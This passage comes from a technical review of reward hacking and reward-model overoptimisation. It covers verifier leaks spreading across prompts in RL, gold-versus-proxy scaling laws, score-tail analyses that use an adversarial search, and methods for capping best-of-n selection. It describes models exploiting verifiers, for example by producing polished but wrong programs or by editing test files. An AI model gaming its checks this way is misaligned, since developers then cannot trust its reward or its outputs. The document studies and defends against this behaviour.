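where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a response and a is the probability that a response is both correct and accepted. This never declines as n grows, and it levels off at a/s, the fraction of accepted responses that are correct. If the developer instead ranks the responses by a graded score, the limit depends on the fraction that are correct among the very highest scores, and a crossover becomes possible again.

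Running the verifier several times and taking a majority vote can raise or lower the ceiling. It lowers the ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. Iyengar found that AI judges met this condition on 500 problems from MATH but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

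Pooling responses from many prompts can make training appear to have favoured leaks when it has not. For example, a model might give the correct answer to an easy prompt 90% of the time and a leak 1% of the time, but give each only 1% of the time on a hard prompt. Leaks initially make up 2% of all accepted responses. After strong ideal training, nearly all responses to both prompts are accepted, and leaks make up 26% of them, although the ratio of leaks to correct answers has not changed on either prompt. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the share of leaks for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. They call this average the hack fraction.

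### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Real training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues tested whether the hack fraction stays constant under these conditions, as the filter result predicts. Their prompts are the 64 products of two digits between 2 and 9, and each response is one of the 100 two-digit strings. With so few possible responses, they could calculate the probability of each one exactly.

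On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string, called the leak. The number of prompts sharing the same leak varied from one to all 64, while the total number of accepted errors stayed fixed. The model was a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Its first round of training included some demonstrations of the leaks, so it started reinforcement learning with an accuracy of 44% and a hack fraction of 0.128.

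After reinforcement learning, the hack fraction averaged 0.025 when each leak worked on only one prompt and 0.160 when the same leak worked on all of them. Accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The fall from the starting value to 0.025 is well established, with a standard error of 0.005 over ten runs. The rise to 0.160 is not well established, because those ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56 and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value.

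Other training settings produced much clearer increases. GRPO, a widely used method, draws a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each response relative to the group average. The table gives the average change in the hack fraction from before reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Leak works on one prompt | Leak works on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size chosen by verifier reward | −0.10 | +0.03 |
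| Adam, step size 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Adam, step size 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| GRPO | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Plain gradient steps | −0.08 | +0.87 |

With plain gradient steps and a leak that worked everywhere, accuracy fell to zero. Such failures did not show up in the verifier's reward. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the reward was almost perfect at all three step sizes in the right-hand column.

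The direction of the change depends on the step size, as the third row shows, but in every setting where training converged, the hack fraction ended higher for widely accepted leaks than for narrowly accepted ones.

### How one prompt's reward changes another prompt's answer

The training method raises the probability of responses that do better than the model's current pass rate, and lowers the probability of those that do worse. If the pass rate is r, an accepted response is 1 − r above it and a rejected one is r below it. Suppose that a model is equally likely to give a particular wrong string on every prompt, and that the verifier accepts the string on a fraction u of them. Because the prompts share parameters, the upward and downward pushes add together:

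u(1 − r) − (1 − u)r = u − r.

Training makes the string more common if it works on a larger fraction of prompts than the model currently passes. In the experiment, the pass rate began at about 0.48. A string accepted on one prompt in 64 is therefore pushed down strongly on the other 63, while a string accepted on every prompt is only pushed up. As training raises the pass rate, a string that works on, say, 70% of prompts could first become more common and later less common.

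A correct answer gets reinforcement mainly from its own prompt, because different products mostly have different answers, while a leak that works everywhere gets it from 64 prompts at once. Li and colleagues measured how closely the parameter changes that favour a response agree across prompts. The average cosine was 0.29 for the universal leak and 0.03 for correct answers, where 1 would be complete agreement.

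To confirm that shared parameters caused the effect, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The hack fraction no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the leak. With a universal leak, the hack fraction fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 96%.

The formula u − r is only a rough guide because a model may be more likely to give a wrong string on the prompts that accept it. Li and colleagues therefore replace u with a weighted share that accounts for this. In a separate test, the weighted formula's sign matched the true effect of the other prompts in 93% of averages over prompts, but in only 70% of individual cases. Other interactions between prompts were about as large as the one the formula describes.

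Separate networks also don't match the filter result exactly. If two responses to the same prompt earn equal reward, ordinary gradient steps change the log-ratio of their probabilities in proportion to the difference between those probabilities, so the more common response becomes even more likely relative to the other.

### Consequences for the crossover

The crossover calculations assume that an exploit starts with a fixed probability under π0 and that training must raise it separately on each prompt. In a shared network, success on one prompt can make the same exploit more likely on another. An exploit that works on many prompts may therefore take over earlier than its initial rarity suggests, or even where the calculations predict no crossover. An exploit that rarely works may disappear, even though ideal training would have kept it at its original share.

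With a strong KL penalty, training again matches the calculated result, but this is not always an improvement. For leaks that worked on only one prompt, a penalty weight of 0.3 prevented the other prompts from suppressing the leaks, which kept the hack fraction at its starting value and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

It also matters which of a verifier's errors a developer corrects, not just how many. Li and colleagues trained a model with two kinds of leak, one string that got wrong answers accepted on every prompt and a different string for each prompt. They compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the universal string gave 99% accuracy, and removing the prompt-specific strings gave 91%. At a larger step size, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

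These results come from one very small model with leaks the researchers planted. In a language model, prompts are more likely to share a way of misleading the verifier than an identical string, and nobody has yet measured how strongly such exploits reinforce one another across prompts. Li and colleagues suggest this reinforcement might explain a disagreement between earlier studies. Chuyifei Zhang found that training on test suites with task-specific leaks produced wrong programs that the base model already wrote. Khalifa and colleagues found that training greatly increased a hack that edits the test file, which works on any task.

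## What measured reward models show

Most tasks have no answer key, so checking whether true quality has started to fall requires paying people for many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided that cost in 2022 by using a second reward model in place of people.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as true quality. The researchers used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as better. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning (RL), and recorded the gold score along the way. Here V is the gold score, U is the proxy score, and X is the proxy's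 error in predicting the gold score. All the models shared one basic architecture and the labels had none of the inconsistency of human raters, so the errors may be less extreme than those of a reward model trained on people's judgements.

### The shape of the decline

Gold scores rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and with scores shifted so that the unoptimised model averages zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

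- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- RL: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β vary by method and by proxy. Gao and colleagues note that the RL formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Quality peaks at | d = α/(2β) | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Quality at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Quality is back to its starting level at | 4 times the KL of the peak | 7.4 times the KL of the peak |

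These positions are very sensitive to the ratio α/β. If the ratio is 5 for best-of-n (an illustrative value), the peak is at 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. Increasing the ratio by 10% moves the peak to n of about 5,200. For RL, increasing the ratio from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from 55 nats to 99.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold scores accurately when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so the peak for one proxy could be estimated from others trained in the same way. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

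A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. RL needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score rather than KL, although RL reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to RL had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that these KL penalty results may depend on their training settings.

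The fits locate the peak in quality, but not the crossover where error becomes the more probable source of a high proxy reward. The numbers of good and overrated responses among the high scorers can't be calculated from an average gold score. In several of the worked examples, quality peaked well before the crossover.

### Light tails and falling quality

Heavy-tailed error could explain the decline, so Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

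Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, among other tools. It takes the k largest values and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest value. If the tail is a power law with exponent a, the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k. On the Llama texts it never settled, and the scores looked roughly normal. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and an estimate that stayed near 0.20 over part of the range of k, as it would for a power law with exponent 5. The researchers give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that picks tokens at random.

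Samples of this size contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for text with such scores. Their search method, which others had developed to find text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the highest-scoring text had a Starling score of 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own texts. The probability of that highest-scoring text under Llama was about exp(−1,340).

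Suppose a policy produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama would be 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats, and its mean score would rise by only 0.026. (The paper prints two signs in this calculation incorrectly, but the results are right.) With the same divergence, a developer could keep only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which Kwa and colleagues expect to raise the score far more. The text has a handicap of 1,340 nats and a score advantage of 2.57 over the average response, so by the crossover formula from the two-response case, no tilted policy would produce it often unless λ exceeded about 520, which corresponds to a penalty weight below 0.002.

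Catastrophic Goodhart requires errors that are large relative to the KL divergence, in nats, needed to reach them. This search found none, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it, because heavy tails in V and X could in principle cancel.

Error with such light tails should not have made the gold scores fall if it were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to dependence between error and quality.

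A short calculation, which is not in either paper, supports them. Suppose proxy scores are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and suppose the mean quality of responses with score u is au − bu², for positive a and b. Under a tilt of λ, the mean score is λσ² and the divergence is λ²σ²/2. Mean quality then rises from its starting level by exactly

√2 aσ d − 2bσ² d²,

which is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with α = √2 aσ and β = 2bσ². Best-of-n gives the same expression to leading order. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and σ = 1, quality peaks when the average score is 3.5 standard deviations above its starting level. So normally distributed scores can produce a decline of the observed shape, provided that mean quality bends downwards as the score rises. The RL runs followed a different formula, which is one sign that training without a KL penalty did not follow the path of the ideal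 tilted policy.

A rare exploit could also explain the results, even if error does not depend on quality. In the earlier example of an exploit with an exponential payoff, error was light-tailed and independent of quality, yet quality collapsed under best-of-n. If such an exploit occurred once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 16,000 would contain only one or two cases, probably with modest payoffs, and a plot of the scores would look normal. But ideal tilting would not lower quality in that example, so a rare exploit explains the best-of-n results more easily than the RL results.

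The proxy scores in the 2022 experiments are some evidence against the other explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors. Those scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, as the best of n normally distributed scores does. Exponentially distributed scores would have grown like d², and power-law scores much faster than that.

### Quality at each score rank

A more direct test is to measure how good responses are at each level of the score. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response outscores, and let Q(u) be the mean true quality of responses at rank u. Gui and colleagues call Q the calibration curve. The rank of the best-of-n winner has density n u^(n−1), the same density that gave the formula for its KL divergence, so its mean quality is

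V_n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du.

This is a weighted average of Q. With n = 1, every rank has equal weight, and with n = 64, the top 1% of scores has 47% of the weight. A developer with one pool of scored and checked responses can therefore calculate the best-of-n curve for every n up to the pool's size.

On checkable problems, Q(u) is the fraction of responses at rank u that are correct. Where Q(u) is below one half, the reward is more likely to come from reward-model error than from true quality, so the crossover is where the curve passes one half.

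The benefit of one more sample has a similar formula. A new response matters only if it beats the current winner, and it then changes quality by the difference in Q between the two ranks. The chance that the current winner is below rank u and the new response is above it is u^n(1 − u), which gives

V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor u^n(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so a bend in Q at the 75th percentile has the most effect around n = 3, and one at the 99th percentile around n = 99.

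If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the best-of-n curve. Each increase in n multiplies the factor at rank u by u, which shrinks the contribution from the rising part of Q, at lower ranks, faster than the contribution from the falling part, at higher ranks. Once the falling part outweighs the rising part, it continues to do so for every larger n, so the first n at which another sample stops helping is the best n overall.

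*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, which introduced the term "hacking threshold", states a stronger result. Its theorem on a single turning point covers best-of-n with any bounded true reward. A constructed example shows that this is too broad. In the example, responses are wrong in the bottom half of scores, right from there to the 99th percentile, wrong again up to the 99.99th, and right above that, so V_n = 0.99^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.9999^n.

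| n | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 460 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

Accuracy changes direction twice. By the shape theorem of Gui and colleagues, the best-of-n curve can have fewer turning points than Q but never more, so it turns at most once if Q does. If quality declines along the best-of-n curve, Q must also decline somewhere. The same holds exactly for curves measured from a finite pool, however noisy they are.

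The average Q over many prompts can rise and fall more than once even if quality peaks only once on each prompt. This may happen, for example, if quality peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would then miss later gains.

### Solving for the best n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* turns the idea of a single peak into a tuning method, HedgeTune. A developer collects responses with both proxy scores and true ratings, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the n at which the derivative of V_n is zero:

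∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

The method also tunes soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random with exponential weights. The developer keeps n fixed and adjusts the tilt λ until true quality and rank have zero covariance among the selected responses. This is the condition for a quality peak under tilting, with rank in place of proxy reward.

A third option, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. It closely matches a tilted policy, with a KL gap of at most 0.007 nats at the same mean score. This comparison assumes scores are uniform between 0 and 1, as ranks are. It does not apply to raw scores with long tails, where selection and tilting can differ greatly.

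In one test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top 5% of scores. Once n reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-n had an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. A second test, with no planted defect, followed the design of the 2022 experiments. It used a public reward model as the standard of quality, small 44-million-parameter proxies, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some of the proxies trained with a quarter of the labels wrong, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, and tuning recovered the peak. With others, true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was not to optimise at all.

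This one-time calibration requires true ratings, which are hard to get in practice. A developer can use ratings from a stronger and more expensive judge instead, but the reward model is then measured against a standard that includes the judge's errors.

### One clear failure in mathematics

Gui and colleagues measured calibration curves on real responses. Their first test used 256 answers from one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored every answer with and without the question, giving 16 combinations of reward model, dataset and scoring condition. The researchers counted a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 256, adjusted for the choice of peak, was entirely above zero.

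The only combination that passed this test was the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH without the question. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

To find the cause, they ran two more versions for this model, one that replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted and one that paired each answer with the wrong question. In the next table, rank accuracy is how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same problem. The top-1% column compares accuracy among the highest-scoring 1% of answers with average accuracy.

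| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Top 1% against average | Best n tested | Drop by n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question omitted, with a note | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point (−1.4 to 3.4) |

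The missing question cannot fully explain the answer-only version's failure, because the version with a note also lacked the question and showed no clear decline. The answer-only version also presented the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant, and this unfamiliar format may have caused much of the failure. A preference for longer answers does not explain it either, because the highest-scoring answers in that version were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a marked final answer.

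The error appeared well below the extreme tail. An exact calculation from the ranks put the best n at 3, which corresponds to a bend in Q near the 75th percentile, so a developer could have found the problem with a few answers per question. A poor ranking does not always lead to a measurable decline. The same reward model had a rank accuracy of only 57% on GSM8K without the question, but answer accuracy there fell by just 0.2 points.

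### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

The second test used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Its five tasks are mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each task, giving 65 pairs of model and task. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 with the average accuracy for the same prompt.

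In 59 pairs the top four were better than average. The other six were all on MBPP+:

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top four against average | Best n tested | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
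| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |

Only Eurus met the strict test for a rise followed by a fall. For the last four models, any selection did harm, so there was no turning point.

Kwa and colleagues also measured Starling's scores and found them to be roughly normal. They used ordinary chat text, not programs, so the results don't conflict. Together, the results show that a reward model can have light-tailed scores and still prefer wrong answers to right ones on some task.

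The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python, define the required function and include a description of it. They were less likely to contain examples or checks. These are only associations, but they are consistent with the reward models scoring programs higher for presentation.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the responses. Among programs from Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13 points better than average, but among programs from Claude 3 Haiku they were 13 points worse. The other five reward models in the table also improved selection for some language models and worsened it for others. A test on one reference policy may therefore not hold for another, even with the same task and reward model.

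To check the method, the researchers included a crude scorer that rewards wordiness. Its top four responses were worse than average on all five tasks, so the test could have detected reward-model failures outside programming, where it found none. However, pools of 32 responses leave much of the tail unexamined.

### Choosing a cap in advance

A warning is useful only if it works on responses that weren't used to produce it, so Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pair into two halves. If the top four responses in one half were worse than average, they chose the best n for that half and capped n at that value in the other half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves.

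Over all 65 pairs, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. On the six failing pairs, the average gain was 9.2 points, which accounts for almost all of the overall gain. Four of the six gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The best n in most of these cases was 1, so applying the cap often meant not using the reward model at all.

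Soft best-of-n, tuned on the same data, did about as well as the cap, with gains of 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the failing pairs. Unlike the cap, it doesn't identify which reward models are causing problems.

The researchers also compared three ways to predict where a cap would help on the unused half. A cap clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases. In the first column of the table, a score of 1 means the predictor ranks all 9 of those cases above the others, and guessing would score 0.5. Average precision is a stricter measure for rare events, and guessing would score about 0.07.

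| Predictor | Ranking score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the top four responses | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.057 |

The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. Ordinary rank accuracy, which developers often measure anyway, predicted these failures about as well as a statistic designed for the tail, because the reward models that failed at the top were poor rankers generally. The earlier simulations with unequal noise showed that a good ranker can also fail at the top, but this didn't happen in any of these 65 pairs.

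The spread of the highest scores did worse than guessing. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule for checkable problems also uses only the scores, but it relies on an assumption about which cluster of scores is correct, and without some such assumption, scores carry no information about quality.

### Reading the tail of the score

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, nevertheless use the score distribution to decide how cautious selection should be on each prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and look at how closely the responses crowd towards the maximum. If r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score, their version of the Hill estimator is

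κ = (1/K) Σ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)], summed over the top K responses,

with K of about √n. It corresponds to a model in which a response has a score within g of the maximum with probability g^(1/κ). When κ is 0.1, a score above 0.9 has a probability of one in 10 billion. When κ is 10, it has a probability of 79%.

Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed. That is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning, in which a heavy tail consists of rare and enormous values. They derive bounds on the loss of true reward which suggest that selection can be bold when top scores are rare, and should be cautious when they are common. Their method therefore picks a response at random with weights

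[1 + (a − 1)λU]^(1/(a−1)), where a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

For small κ, a is close to 1 and the weights are close to the exponential weights used in soft best-of-n. For large κ, a approaches 2 and the weights become linear in the score, as they are under a chi-squared penalty. The developer has to choose κ₀, and the researchers usually set it to the median κ over all prompts.

Tests of the method covered GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three language models, four reward models and n up to 1,024. In the reported results, accuracy under best-of-n often rose and then fell as n grew, accuracy with linear weights stopped improving early, and the adaptive method avoided both problems. The same pattern appeared on general instructions with a reward model as the judge.

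These declines are hard to reconcile with the results of Gui and colleagues, who found almost no failures on mathematics. Hsu and colleagues used larger samples and mostly smaller reward models, and did not apply the same strict test for a decline. Sample size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because average accuracy in Yano and colleagues' experiments kept rising up to n = 8,192. Nobody has yet run the different reward models on the same pool.

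Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy for n below 50, where K is at most 7, and that it can be inaccurate when scores form several clusters. More fundamentally, squaring every gap between a score and the maximum doubles κ but does not change the ranking of responses, so the whole best-of-n curve stays the same. κ therefore describes how the scores are spaced, not how good the top responses are. This spacing matters for methods that use the size of a score and not only its rank. Gui and colleagues could not include the method in their comparison because their reward models had no known maximum score.

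### What a finite sample cannot reveal

All of these tests have the same blind spot. Suppose that a reward model is reliable except in the top 0.001% of scores, where every response is wrong. The bound of Gui and colleagues, mentioned earlier for rare heavy-tailed errors, limits how much this defect can change the accuracy of best-of-n:

| n | Largest possible effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.03 points |
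| 256 | 0.26 points |
| 10,000 | 9.5 points |
| 100,000 | 63 points |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9 points |

With pools of 32 or 256 responses, the effect is far smaller than the margin of error. In general, n samples cannot reveal a defect that lies well within the top 1/n of scores. More precisely, Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n curve measured up to some n, and any margin of error, another possible curve agrees with it within that margin over that range and later falls back to its own unoptimised mean.

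Adding prompts makes the measured curve more precise but does not extend it. The MATH pool contains 128,000 answers, and one or two of them might well come from the defective region. But with only 256 answers per problem, a developer cannot tell whether such an answer is in the top 0.001% for its problem or just the top 0.4%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one response from the top fraction δ on a given prompt, a developer needs about 3/δ samples, or 300,000 in this example.

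Extrapolation requires an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail. Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from n = 1,000 to 60,000, which shows that gold scores can follow a smooth curve well beyond the data used to choose it, but does not rule out a defect in the top millionth of scores. Gui and colleagues recommend estimating the error tail from the scores of low-quality responses, but that estimate can also miss a rare heavy-tailed component.

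Deliberate search can find much less probable text than sampling can. The text that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling was so improbable that no feasible number of draws from Llama would have produced it. Such a search can prove that a high-scoring error is reachable at low KL divergence, but finding nothing does not rule one out.

The limit matters most for RL, which can move a policy far from where it started. Reaching a divergence of 30 nats by selecting responses from the original model would mean keeping about one in 10 trillion, and no developer can check that many. The comparison is rough because some of RL's divergence comes from changes unrelated to the score. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose checking responses from the optimised policy itself, which at least puts the labels on the kind of output that training has made common.
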